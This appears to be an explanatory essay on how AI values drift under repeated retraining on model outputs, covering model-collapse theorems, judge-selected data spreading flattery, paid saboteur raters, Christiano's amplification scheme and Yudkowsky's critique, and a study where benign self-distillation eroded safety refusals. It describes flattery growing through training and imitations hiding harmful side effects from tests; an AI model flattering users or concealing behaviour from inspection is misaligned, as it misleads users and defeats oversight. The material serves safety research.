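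Their theorem on Gaussians sounds more alarming than the bluntness example. The variance shrinks to zero with probability 1, yet the expected squared distance between the model and the original data grows without limit. The results differ because they estimate the variance by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which corrects the average shrinkage. The expected variance then stays at σ_0², and the mean's expected squared displacement grows by σ_0²/n each round. Individual chains still collapse, because a rise of 10 per cent followed by a fall of 10 per cent leaves 99 per cent, and such losses compound. A few chains with enormous variance keep the average variance from falling. With large samples, half of all chains under this rule end within about 8 points of their starting bluntness, compared with about 5 under maximum likelihood.

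Averages can also understate the typical loss of variance under maximum likelihood. After 100 rounds of 100 samples, the expected variance is 37 per cent of the original, but the median chain retains only about 13 per cent. Correcting the bias in the variance estimate roughly halves the typical rate of loss but does not stop it. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) similarly reports that bias in the estimator worsens the loss of diversity, and proposes a correction that slows it.

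In their text experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articies into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model continue each block by another 64. They trained the next model on these continuations. Performance on the original text got worse when they kept none of the original data, but only slightly worse when they included a random 10 per cent of it in each round. Later models produced more of the text that the first model would have been very likely to produce, and also some that it would almost never have produced.

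The experiment does not isolate sampling error, because the team generated the text with beam search. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so it removes variety in every round no matter how large the data set is.

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, studied that effect directly, mainly in image models trained from scratch in each generation. They compared loops that used only synthetic images, added the same real images every time, or added fresh real images. With only synthetic images and plain random sampling, quality and variety declined, and by the tenth generation a model of handwritten digits produced illegible shapes. When the team sampled closer to the most typical images, the digits stayed readable, but variety disappeared faster.

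In the Gaussian example, if each model samples with only 70 per cent of its fitted variance and the fitting rule is unbiased, the expected variance falls to 17 per cent of its original value in five rounds. With 100 samples per round, the mean typically shifts by only 1.5 points on the bluntness scale before it stops moving. By the same logic, a developer who generates training data with cautious sampling settings would largely preserve a model's average tendencies but lose the variation around them.

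Alemohammad and colleagues found a faint cross-hatched pattern in generated faces that grew stronger with every generation, and they suggest it may come from the model's architecture. Random errors partly cancel, so their combined size grows at first with the square root of the number of rounds. An error that every learner makes in the same direction grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and larger data sets do not remove it. Such a shared error seems a more plausible cause of value drift in large models than random sampling error.

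### Mixing in real data

In both groups' experiments, real data slowed the decline. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, worked out when it can hold a loop in place. In each round the developers train on the original real data plus λ times as much data from the current model. With unlimited samples, a model with weights θ_t has the successor

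$$\theta_{t+1} = \underset{\theta'}{\arg\max}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log p_{\theta'}(x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\theta_t}}[\log p_{\theta'}(x)]\Big)$$

The first term measures how well the new model fits the real data, and the second measures how well it fits its predecessor's outputs. If several solutions are equally good locally, the new model is the one nearest to θ_t, as tends to happen in a continual loop.

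Let θ* be the model that best fits the real data. By definition, it maximises the first term. If the loop starts at θ*, it also maximises the second term, because no distribution fits a model's outputs better than the model that generated them. θ* is therefore a fixed point for any λ.

Whether the loop returns to θ* after a small disturbance is a separate question, because the disturbed model's outputs carry the disturbance into the next round. Bertrand and colleagues prove that it does return if

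$$\lambda\Big(1 + \frac{L\varepsilon}{\alpha}\Big) < \frac{1}{2}$$

Here ε is the distance between the best possible model and the real data, measured by how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The number α describes how sharply the fit to the real data worsens as the weights move away from θ*, and L limits how much that sharpness can vary from one data point to another. A worse match between the best model and the data requires a larger share of real data. When the match is perfect, ε is zero and the condition becomes λ < 1/2, so the real data must outnumber the synthetic data by more than two to one.

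For λ = 1/4 and a perfect match, their bound implies that a small deviation shrinks to at most about a third of its size each round. The bound is cautious, as the bluntness example with unlimited samples shows. There, the new mean is a weighted average of the real mean and the current one, so each round multiplies a deviation by λ/(1 + λ). The deviation halves each round when there is as much synthetic data as real data, and still shrinks by a tenth when there is nine times as much. Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. Some real data is necessary in general, though, since a Gaussian trained only on its own samples collapses.

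The guarantee is also local. It covers only loops that start close enough to θ*, and the theorem does not specify how close. If training starts far from the best possible model, the loop might settle somewhere else, even if that model matches the data well.

With finite samples, every round adds a new error. Under an extra assumption that larger samples bring each fit close to the ideal one, Bertrand and colleagues bound the total, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

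$$\|\theta_t - \theta^*\| \le \Big(\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + \frac{a}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\log\frac{bt}{\delta}}\Big)\sum_{l=0}^{t}\rho^l + \rho^t\,\|\theta_0 - \theta^*\|$$

Here ρ < 1 is the factor by which deviations shrink each round, ε_opt is the error from imperfect optimisation, and a and b are constants. In a loop without real data, an error in the mean persists until later errors happen to offset it. With real data in the loop, the error fades, as does the starting deviation, which is the last term. If ρ is one third, the accumulated error is at most one and a half times the bound on a single round's error. That bound rises with the number of rounds, but only through the square root of a logarithm. The model therefore stays near θ* without settling exactly on it.

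Their experiments with image models broadly match the theory. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, remained stable on small photographs of objects even with equal amounts of real and synthetic data. On faces, the same type of model was stable only when there was less than half as much synthetic data as real data. Every model trained on synthetic data alone deteriorated.

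Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that reusing the same real data only delays the decline and that preventing it requires fresh data. Bertrand and colleagues dispute this because their theorem does not require fresh data. But the theorem covers models trained by maximum likelihood, and the face generator Alemohammad's team used, StyleGAN2, is trained to produce images that a second network classifies as real, so both groups could be right about the loops they studied.

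For values, where the fixed point lies matters as much as whether it is stable. The loop returns to the best fit to the real data, whatever values those data contain. If 10 per cent of human answers are flattering, then under the theorem the loop keeps flattery near 10 per cent. If developers had reduced flattery to 2 per cent by preference training, retraining on the mixture of human and model answers would tend to raise it back towards 10 per cent.

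### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later theorists have tested how much of this depends on convenient assumptions. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), proofs that clean data mitigates collapse now cover several families of statistical model, including linear models and softmax classifiers. But in *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) constructed families that can collapse after one round. The model first fits n real samples very well, but when it is refit with n synthetic samples added, it collapses with a probability that does not shrink as n grows. These families are artificial and change with the sample size, but they show that a good first model and a training set that is half real do not guarantee stability by themselves. The smoothness assumptions in Bertrand's theorem also matter.

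Turgeman and Tirer ask what happens when new human data keeps arriving and nobody can tell it from generated data. Their Gaussian model trains on everything so far. Suppose round t adds b_t samples, of which a share r_t is real on average, and brings the total to N_{t+1}. The model converges to the true distribution if and only if

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} r_t\,\frac{b_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty$$

Each term is the share of the enlarged pool that is newly added real data. Any constant r_t above zero satisfies the condition, even 1 per cent. With batches of constant size, the condition also holds if r_t falls as 1/ln t, but not if it falls as 1/√t.

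That is reassuring only over very long periods. Once generated samples make up more than half of each batch, the mean converges more slowly than it would with real data alone. Halving its squared error takes 32 times as much data if 90 per cent of each batch is synthetic, and about 10¹⁵ times as much at 99 per cent. In the simulated setting, the error initially rises by 25 per cent in the first case and 62 per cent in the second, so a developer who runs ten rounds might see only the increase.

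*Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a much more pessimistic result, in which as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can halt progress in generalisation. This result concerns whether a model keeps improving as its data set grows, not whether errors build up over rounds of retraining, and a model could stop improving without drifting.

Other work shows that the fixed point can move. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses a loop that mixes fresh real data into every round and finds that truncation error alone is enough to cause progressive drift away from the data. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) considers several models that train on one another's outputs. The solution each model would reach alone remains a fixed point if all the models have the same real data distribution and the same best fit to it. This guarantee does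 not apply to companies with different human data, and one company's model could take on tendencies from another's.

### Values as features of a distribution

All these theorems are about probability distributions, and they represent a value only as a feature of a distribution, such as an average score or the share of answers with some property. A small change in the distribution can be a large change in a value. For example, if a model gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 10,000 answers and its successor does so in 10 of every 10,000, dangerous advice has become ten times as common, although the change affects fewer than one answer in a thousand. A bound on the distance between weights is even harder to interpret, because it does not specify which behaviour a change in the weights will alter.

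The Gaussian example also assumes that bluntness varies independently of other tendencies. In a neural network, many tendencies depend on the same weights, so training on one can shift another. The mathematics allows for this in principle, but none of these theorems predicts which tendencies will shift together.

The fixed-point argument also depends on training by imitation. A model is already the best fit to its own outputs, so imitating them further does not push it in any direction. DPO also pushes a model away from rejected answers, so the theorem of Bertrand and colleagues does not cover it. The growth of planted traits that Roe and colleagues observed under continual DPO therefore does not contradict the theorem.

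## What theory predicts when a judge selects the training data

When a judge chooses which answers the next model learns from, training pushes the model toward the judge's preferences, whereas imitation alone doesn't push it in any particular direction. As long as those preferences stay the same, the push is in the same direction every round.

### A slight lean, repeated

Suppose a model flatters the user in a share x of its answers. It writes two answers to each prompt, a judge picks one, and the next model imitates the picks perfectly. If both answers flatter, or neither does, the judge's choice can't affect flattery. The two differ with probability 2x(1 − x), and in those cases the judge picks the flattering answer 55 per cent of the time. The next model's share is

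$$x_{t+1} = x_t^2 + 0.55 \cdot 2x_t(1-x_t) = x_t + 0.1\,x_t(1-x_t)$$

Someone who checked a few dozen of the judge's decisions could not tell this lean from chance. If 10 per cent of answers are flattering at the start, the lean adds only 0.9 of a percentage point in the first round, but the share reaches 23 per cent after ten rounds, 44 per cent after 20 and 86 per cent after 40. Growth speeds up until half the answers are flattering, because more pairs contain one answer of each kind, and then it slows. Each round multiplies the ratio of flattering to frank answers by about 1.1. The cruder filter in the financial-advice example, which threw out half of the cautious answers, doubled the equivalent ratio each round. A judge that picked flattery 51 per cent of the time would bring the share from 10 to only 12 per cent in ten rounds.

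Now suppose part of each round's training data comes from a fixed source, such as a stock of human answers, in which 10 per cent of the answers are flattering.

| Share of data from the fixed source | After 10 rounds | After 20 | After 40 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 44% | 86% | 100% |
| One twentieth | 19% | 30% | 46% | 57% |
| One tenth | 17% | 22% | 26% | 28% |
| One fifth | 14% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

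The long-run share of flattery depends steeply on how much of the data the source supplies. While flattery is rare, selection multiplies its share by almost 1.1 each round, and dilution from a source that supplies one eleventh of the data offsets that growth. If the source contained no flattery, supplying more than one eleventh of the data would eventually eliminate flattery, while supplying one twentieth would let it settle at 47 per cent. A ten-round trial would hardly distinguish these cases, because the shares for a tenth and a twentieth would differ by only two percentage points at the end.

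### What retraining on selected samples converges to

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved general results of which the flattery example is a special case. In each round the model p_t generates K candidates, and a judge picks one with probability proportional to e^{r(y)}, where r(y) is the reward, or appeal, of answer y. With two candidates, a 55 per cent preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. If the next model fits the picks perfectly, then

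$$p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_{K-1}\sim p_t}\!\left[\frac{K\,e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + \sum_{i=1}^{K-1} e^{r(y_i)}}\right]$$

The expectation is the factor by which selection raises or lowers the answer's probability. It can't exceed K, so with two candidates no answer can more than double its share in a round. As K grows, the factor approaches e^{r(y)} divided by the average of e^{r} over the model's answers. In the flattery example, a very large pool of candidates would make flattery spread roughly twice as fast, reaching 45 per cent after ten rounds and 86 per cent after 20, even though the judge's preferences are the same.

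The average of e^{r} rises every round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r(y)}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

where r_* is the highest reward the original model can reach. The reward goes on rising as long as the model's answers differ in reward, and it stops only when they are all equally good in the judge's eyes. Ferbach and colleagues show that this final level is the maximum. If the original model gives the top-reward answers some probability to begin with, the loop converges to the original model restricted to those answers, in their original proportions.

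Those proportions matter for traits the judge ignores. For example, a judge might reward confidence and be indifferent to flattery. If 10 per cent of all the original model's answers contain flattery, but 30 per cent of its most confident ones do, the loop ends with flattery in 30 per cent of answers.

The result also connects selection with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the longer procedure that DPO replaced, where β again sets how closely the model stays to its reference. With a very large pool of candidates, t rounds of selecting and imitating give the same model as one RLHF run with β = 1/t. Ten rounds correspond to β = 0.1, and each additional round lets the model move further from the original. Users who repost the images or answers they like can unintentionally have the same effect on later models that train on the web.

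Mixing in real data changes the limit. With selection, the model that best fits the human data is no longer a fixed point, because the judge pushes the model off it in the next round. The loop settles where the judge's push balances the pull of the data, as in the table. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^{r} stays above its level in the reference data, and they also bound the distance between the model and those data. The bound holds only when the share of reference data exceeds (K − 1)/K, which is half for two candidates and three quarters for four. The loops in the table don't meet this condition but settle anyway, so here too the condition seems stricter than necessary.

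Their experiments used an image generator and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each round, the generator produced 50,000 images, and they kept 2,500 for retraining. When the reward was the probability a classifier gave to "airplane", nearly all the generated images were airplanes within ten rounds. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in any class, a criterion that looks neutral. The mix of classes grew increasingly uneven because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. When two thirds of the retraining data was real, the classes stayed roughly even and the reward still rose.

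### The Price equation and the breeder's equation

Biologists have long had a way to account for how selecting for one trait changes others. Dmitry Belyaev, a Soviet geneticist, bred foxes only for tameness and within a few generations also got floppy ears and curled tails. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) compares his foxes with language models that pick up unintended traits in training. The paper derives the Price equation for such models. George Price published the equation in 1970 to describe how the average of a trait changes under selection.

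Let s(y) be the amount of a trait in an answer, T the average of s over the model's answers, and ω(y) the factor by which an answer's probability changes in one step. The new average is the old one with every answer reweighted by ω. If the trait of an answer may itself change by Δs, then

$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega(s+\Delta s)] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

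The second equality holds because ω averages to 1. The covariance is the selection term, and the remainder is the transmission term. In the flattery example, ω is 1.1 − 0.1x for a flattering answer and 1 − 0.1x for a frank one. These differ by 0.1, so the covariance is 0.1x(1 − x), which matches the growth formula.

A trait can covary with the judge's choices even if the judge does not select for it. Soubki and colleagues simulated a learner with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, and rewarded only a hidden quality. A trait spread if it was more common among high-quality answers and declined if it was rarer among them. They also tested the equation on small language models.

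In their version, the transmission term is zero for any trait that can be read directly from the text, because a flattering sentence stays flattering whichever model writes it. Their ω compares the model before and after training, so it already includes the effects of training. For a self-training loop, it can be more useful to define ω by the judge's picks alone. The transmission term then measures how much of the trait is lost or gained between those picks and the next model's behaviour. In the first round of the example, selection adds 0.9 of a point of flattery. If training then removed one point, flattery would fall by 0.1 of a point even though the judge favoured it.

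The breeder's equation adds an assumption about that loss, namely that offspring inherit a fixed fraction of the difference selection makes. *Method of Moments Estimation of High-Dimensional Covariance Using a Parametric Model* (2026), a work on statistics for genetics, gives the form for several traits at once:

$$\Delta \bar z = G P^{-1} s$$

Here s lists the differences in average traits between the selected parents and the whole population, P describes how the traits vary together, and G describes the part of that variation that offspring inherit. For one trait, G/P is the heritability. Suppose all answers average 50 on the bluntness scale and the answers a judge picks average 52. If the next model takes on half of the difference, bluntness rises by one point. In Price's terms, selection contributes plus two and transmission minus one. When G links several traits, selecting for bluntness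 also changes the traits linked to it, just as Belyaev's foxes, selected for tameness, also developed floppy ears.

Part of any apparent gain from selection is luck, which offspring don't inherit. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) treats the breeder's equation as one case of this effect. It studies systems that edit their own programs and keep an edit if the test score improves. When the systems reused the same 16 test items throughout, the final program's score was 13 to 20 points above its true performance. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. A judge's scores for the answers it has just picked should be too high for the same reason.

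These equations help identify the source of a change, but they don't forecast it. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, calls the Price equation a tautology, true by its notation. The equation takes this round's covariance as given, and the covariance will be different next round because the population has changed. Predicting change over forty rounds requires a further assumption, such as that the judge's preferences stay constant.

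### Raters who disagree, cheat or change their minds

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) allows raters to differ in taste and to choose inconsistently. The loop still converges, but without reference data, a small change in the reward can cause a large change in where it ends up. In the flattery example, a judge that picks flattery 50.1 per cent of the time eventually leads to only flattery, while one that picks it 49.9 per cent of the time leads to none. With reference data above the same threshold of (K − 1)/K, small changes in the reward cause only small changes in the outcome.

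Some raters may deliberately pick outputs that ordinary users dislike. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) describes a rival company that pays people to do this. The loop still raises the reward to ordinary users if what they value and what the saboteurs reward have a positive covariance over the model's current outputs, but this is no longer guaranteed if the covariance is negative.

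When honest raters have only a slight preference, a small share of saboteurs can reverse it. Suppose honest raters pick the frank answer 55 per cent of the time and saboteurs always pick the flattering one. Flattery starts to gain once saboteurs make just over 9 per cent of the choices. The result doesn't depend on motive, so a group of sincere raters with a strong and unusual taste would have the same effect.

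Wei and Zhang tried this on CIFAR-10 with simulated users who ranked the image classes, with airplanes first. Reversing a carefully chosen 20 per cent of the preference labels made the model produce mostly the classes these users liked least. With a random 20 per cent reversed, it still produced a fair number of airplanes and cars. Adding real images pulled the output back towards the mix in those images rather than the mix the users wanted, so a fixed source of real data limits the damage from a bad judge but doesn't restore a good judge's influence.

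Training on another model's outputs can also weaken or reverse the benefit of human selection. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analyse two models that train on each other's outputs. More human selection always improves an isolated model's fit to its users' preferences. When there are two models, selection applied to one also changes the other, whose outputs then feed back into the first model's training and can offset the improvement or make the fit worse.

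In all of these theoretical models, people's tastes stay fixed while the generative model changes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets tastes shift a little in each round towards whatever the model has been producing. Without reference data, every possible output becomes an end state, because if the model produced only that output, users would come to prefer it and nothing would change any more. An output with a large enough early advantage, both in the model and in users' tastes, eventually takes over completely.

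A version of the flattery example shows how this differs from a fixed lean. In this version, the judge picks the flattering answer with probability 0.5 + 0.1(x − 0.5), where x is the share of flattering answers, so it mildly favours whichever kind is more common. At a share of 60 per cent, it picks flattery 51 per cent of the time, and flattery grows. At 10 per cent, it picks flattery 46 per cent of the time, and flattery fades. Both extremes are stable, and flattery moves towards 0 or 100 per cent depending on whether its share starts below or above 50 per cent.

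In the experiments of Wei and colleagues, the model came to draw what users had preferred at the start, whether airplanes or cats. When that was airplanes, it drew them more than 95 per cent of the time after 20 rounds. This is weaker evidence for the influence of changing tastes than it seems, because tastes moved by only 1 per cent a round. Over four fifths of the original preference remained at the end, and a loop with fixed tastes would presumably have produced the same result.

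When real images made up 90 per cent of each batch as reference data, both starting points led to a nearly even mix of classes. The theorem guarantees a single end state only when reference data make up more than five sixths of the total, and the required share rises as users' choices become sharper. At the sharpness used in the experiments, the guarantee would require fewer than one image in ten billion to be generated. The runs evidently worked with one in ten, so the condition gives little idea of how much reference data a developer needs.

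### When the judge is the model itself

If a frozen copy of the model judges every round, its bias stays constant and the growth formula applies unchanged. If the newest model judges each round, the outcome depends on how retraining changes its bias.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an extreme case, in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the current model gives it. Under the large-pool formula of Ferbach and colleagues, this reward makes each answer's new probability proportional to the square of its old one. If there are only two possible answers, with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, the more likely answer rises to 69, 84 and 96 per cent over three rounds. An answer that starts at 10 per cent falls to about 1 per cent after one round. Because the reward doesn't depend on an answer's content, training amplifies whatever the model was already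 most likely to write.

When answers can be worded in many ways, the more common trait may not be the one that spreads. Suppose frank answers have 60 per cent of the probability, spread evenly over a hundred wordings, and flattering answers have 40 per cent, spread evenly over ten. Each flattering wording then has a probability of 4 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent for each frank one, and after a single round flattering answers have 82 per cent of the total. A judge of this kind favours stock phrases and therefore reinforces whatever attitude they express.

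Real judges rate quality instead of reporting a probability, but their ratings can closely track probabilities. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the scores of a judge built from the same model as the writer correlated at 0.98 or higher with the writer's original probabilities. Experiments have directly studied the self-preference bias that results. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about very simple text generators that predict each word from the few before it. Selection that only reflects the statistics of the existing text erodes its longer-range structure, while selection by an outside standard of quality can preserve it.

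It is less clear whether a judge's taste changes along with its writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) examined two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at successive stages of training. Their writing became more predictable at every stage after the first, but their preference for predictable stories grew by less than one percentage point on the best estimate, with an upper bound of about 5 points. This suggests that a judge's taste is fairly steady, which is closer to the fixed lean than to the squaring rule. A shift at the upper bound could still matter, because a 5-point lean took flattery from 10 to 86 per cent in forty rounds. Training also left the judges more easily swayed by an answer's length and position, and a preference for long answers can spread any trait that is more common in them.

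### What these models assume away

Most of the theorems assume unlimited samples. With finite samples, chance also affects which traits spread, as Riis stresses. For a common trait, the judge's preference has a much larger effect than chance. With 10,000 picks a round and a trait share of 10 per cent, the 55 per cent lean adds 0.9 of a percentage point, while the typical random error is 0.3. A trait that appears in a single answer has only about an 18 per cent chance of escaping early extinction, even though the judge favours it. If it appears in ten answers, the chance is about 86 per cent.

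The models also assume that each round of training fits the selected data perfectly. If the fit is always incomplete, the effect depends on the type of loop. Suppose each new model moves nine tenths of the way from its starting weights' behaviour to that of the selected data. In a continual loop, this only slows the growth. In a restarted loop, the remaining tenth is always the original model's behaviour, which has the same effect as taking a tenth of the data from a fixed source. Flattery then settles near 28 per cent instead of taking over. This may partly explain why restarting mostly stopped the growth of planted traits in the DPO experiments of Roe and colleagues.

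The theory fits DPO only loosely. Zhao and colleagues point out that choosing between two candidates uses the same preference model as DPO, but they describe their loop as only DPO-like. Unlike imitating the picks, DPO can raise a trait above its share among them, because it also pushes the model away from rejected answers. The growth formula may well understate how fast the trait grows under DPO.

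These theoretical models assume that selection only redistributes probability among answers the model could already give, so training can never produce an answer better or worse than those available at the start. Of their assumptions, this one seems furthest from how real models behave. A neural network trained on mildly flattering answers may start to produce stronger flattery than any it was shown, or to flatter on subjects that never came up in training.

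## The argument that values survive if every round preserves them

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a loop that would make a model more capable in every round without changing its values. The argument for it is by induction. If the first model has the right values and no step of a round damages them, they survive any number of rounds.

### How iterated distillation and amplification works

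*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's scheme, describes a trade-off for developers. Rewarding a model for good results may take it beyond human ability, but if the reward is even slightly wrong, the highest-scoring behaviour could be disastrous. Training the model to imitate people is safer but limits it to roughly what people can do. Christiano wanted the safety of imitation without that limit.

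The summary's example is a personal assistant. A person trains a first model, A[0], to do the job as they would. A[0] is no better at it than the person, but it is faster, and many copies can run at once. In the amplification step, the person does the job with the copies' help. One copy finds a time for a recurring meeting, another chooses lunch, a third balances the client's budget, and the person combines the results. This team is slow and expensive, but it makes better decisions than the person or the model alone. In the distillation step, developers train a new model, A[1], to reproduce the team's decisions quickly. The person then works with copies of A[1], and that team's decisions train A[2]:

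$$A[t+1] = \mathrm{Distill}\big(\mathrm{Amplify}(H, A[t])\big)$$

H is the person, who takes part in every round.

Christiano's scheme resembles AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go through self-play. Its network suggests moves, a search looks ahead to find better ones, and training teaches the network to predict the search's choice. In Go, the search follows a fixed procedure and the rules determine the winner. But in Christiano's scheme, a person decides how to divide each problem, and nothing outside the team scores the answer.

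A reader of the summary worked out how quickly the teams could grow. If A[0] is useless and each team consists of one person and two copies of the latest model, then A[n] imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people, or 1,023 by the tenth round. Only one of them is an actual person, and about half are imitations that have been through nine rounds of copying.

### The induction

In this argument, a system is aligned if it acts as the person it works for would want. The argument has three premises: A[0] is aligned, a person working with copies of an aligned system forms an aligned team, and a model distilled from an aligned team is aligned. It follows that A[1] is aligned, and by the same reasoning so are A[2] and every later system.

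The logic is sound, but the summary describes amplification and distillation as placeholders for procedures that nobody can yet fully specify. The argument also assumes that some people, given enough time, memory and helpers, could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve.

All three premises treat alignment as something a system either has or lacks. If alignment comes in degrees, experiments can at best support the weaker claim that each model is nearly as aligned as the one before, and small losses in each round can add up over many rounds.

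### Small losses over many rounds

If each round retains 99 per cent of a value, 100 rounds leave 0.99¹⁰⁰ of it, or about 37 per cent. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes the same calculation for alignment techniques. He writes that a technique that is 99.9 per cent accurate becomes 95.12 per cent accurate after 50 generations and 60.5 per cent (more precisely, 60.6) after 500. He concludes that things can go wrong quickly unless the technique is "100% accurate" and there is a theoretical reason to expect it to stay accurate in smarter systems.

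That condition is stricter than the arithmetic requires, because the calculation assumes that nothing ever repairs a loss. Suppose each round loses 1 per cent of the value it inherits and then restores a share c of whatever is missing. The retained value v follows

$$v_{t+1} = 0.99\,v_t + c\,(1 - 0.99\,v_t)$$

| Share of the shortfall repaired each round | Left after 10 rounds | After 100 | In the long run |
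|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| 1% | 91% | 57% | 50% |
| 10% | 94% | 92% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Repairing a tenth of the shortfall each round holds the value at 92 per cent indefinitely. But whoever makes the repair needs a standard that has not drifted with the model. The person in Christiano's scheme might supply one, if they can still recognise a loss in work they could not have done themselves.

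If 99 per cent is instead the chance that a round goes entirely well, multiplying the chances assumes that the rounds fail independently, which they may not. The chance that all 100 rounds go well is still 99 per cent if one flaw in the method ruins either every round or none, but it is zero if no two rounds can both fail, because one of the 100 is then certain to fail. With Clark's 50 rounds at 99.9 per cent, these extremes give 99.9 and 95 per cent, so independence hardly matters over a few dozen rounds. The larger doubt is whether 99.9 per cent is right for later rounds. Gong and colleagues warn that errors accumulate when updates build on earlier mistakes, in which case a success rate from the first few rounds would be too high for the fiftieth.

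### Yudkowsky's challenges and Christiano's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) disputed both the amplification and distillation premises in a critique that MIRI published with Christiano's replies inserted.

He objected to amplification because good people can jointly carry out a process that none of them understands. If each person operates one small part of a computer by following rules, their goodness does not affect what the computer does, because none of them sees what the calculation is for. His test case was a series of workers who each live for one day and can learn algebra but nothing more advanced. He doubted that they could invent an optimisation method based on advanced calculus unless they were blindly running a larger program, in which case none of them could judge whether the method served good ends.

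Christiano replied that he thought misalignment came from specific optimisation pressures, so he wanted to build weak agents without those pressures and combine them without adding any. He was not assuming that good parts make a good whole, and he agreed that a team of aligned agents could still carry out misaligned optimisation, in which case amplification would fail. He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can break difficult thinking into simpler parts, and hoped experiments would settle it.

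Yudkowsky also pointed out that AlphaGo has an outside standard, the result of the game. A Go network trained only to predict where its own further computation would lead has no measure of whether it is playing better or worse. Christiano conceded that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time, but he expected people to reach good enough answers that way.

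The two agreed more about distillation. An exact imitation of a good person would be as good as that person, which Yudkowsky called the central interesting idea in the scheme. He asked how quickly this guarantee weakens as the imitation becomes less exact, and thought the answer depended on the kind of error. An imitation that is exactly like the person but slightly less clever should be safe, but one that an observer merely can't tell apart from the person could do any harm the observer can't detect. For example, a program might solve a Rubik's Cube while making the computer's memory send out mobile-phone signals, and a test of how well it solves cubes would not reveal this. Yudkowsky added that imitating someone exactly can be harder than outperforming them, so a model able to imitate people that closely might already be dangerous.

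Christiano accepted that perfect imitation was implausible and said he had not planned to depend on it. He wanted the amplified team, which is smarter than the model in training, to inspect that model's workings for hidden side effects. He also wanted ways to find the situations where a model would behave worst. He called both problems hard, and said that if either proved impossible to solve, he would be largely convinced he was "doomed". His version of the third premise is therefore that imitation preserves values when someone can inspect the imitator well enough, which is a much weaker claim than the one in the summary.

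Yudkowsky had also heard of a version of the scheme that trained a million predictors and removed the unfaithful ones. Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable and thought even a tenfold one almost hopeless, and he had become pessimistic about that approach anyway. Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme could not produce a powerful aligned AI unless its developers already had one. Christiano called the difficulties legitimate but argued that rival approaches faced most of them too. This reply is a fair defence of the research programme, but it gives no reason to believe the premises.

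### Tests of the two steps

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) reported the first experiments, which built a training signal for difficult problems by combining solutions to easier subproblems. The experiments used small algorithmic tasks, such as finding shortest paths through a network, and a simple program took the person's place. The model learned these tasks without an outside reward. This was evidence that amplification can add ability when problems divide neatly, but finding a shortest path involves no values that could be preserved or lost.

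The summary mentions that Ought, a non-profit, was gathering evidence on the amplification premise and on human problem-solving. Christiano's scheme later became known as a form of scalable oversight, the attempt to align models with limited human supervision. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios but finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

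Recent evidence on distillation is more worrying. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) studied a loop with the same structure as Christiano's, but with a short added text in place of the team. The teacher is the current model with this text in its prompt, and the student is the same model without it. Training moves the student's word-by-word probabilities towards the teacher's, and the updated model becomes the next teacher.

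They trained on only 20 harmful requests, all of which the original models handled safely. The added text was harmless, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". On a separate benchmark of 440 unsafe requests, training with "Excellent" raised Qwen3 14B's compliance rate from 31 to 97 per cent and Phi-4 14B's from 26 to 94 per cent. When the added text was "Do not help with my request", compliance fell or stayed about the same.

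Adding "Excellent" or "I like Owls" to the original model's prompt did not make it more compliant. A developer who checked the first teacher would therefore have found it at least as safe as the student, and its answers to the training requests safe too, so both premises would have seemed to hold. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the text slightly shifted the probabilities of an answer's first few words, where safety training has most of its effect, and that repetition enlarged the shift. If so, the model still refused after the first rounds, but by a smaller margin.

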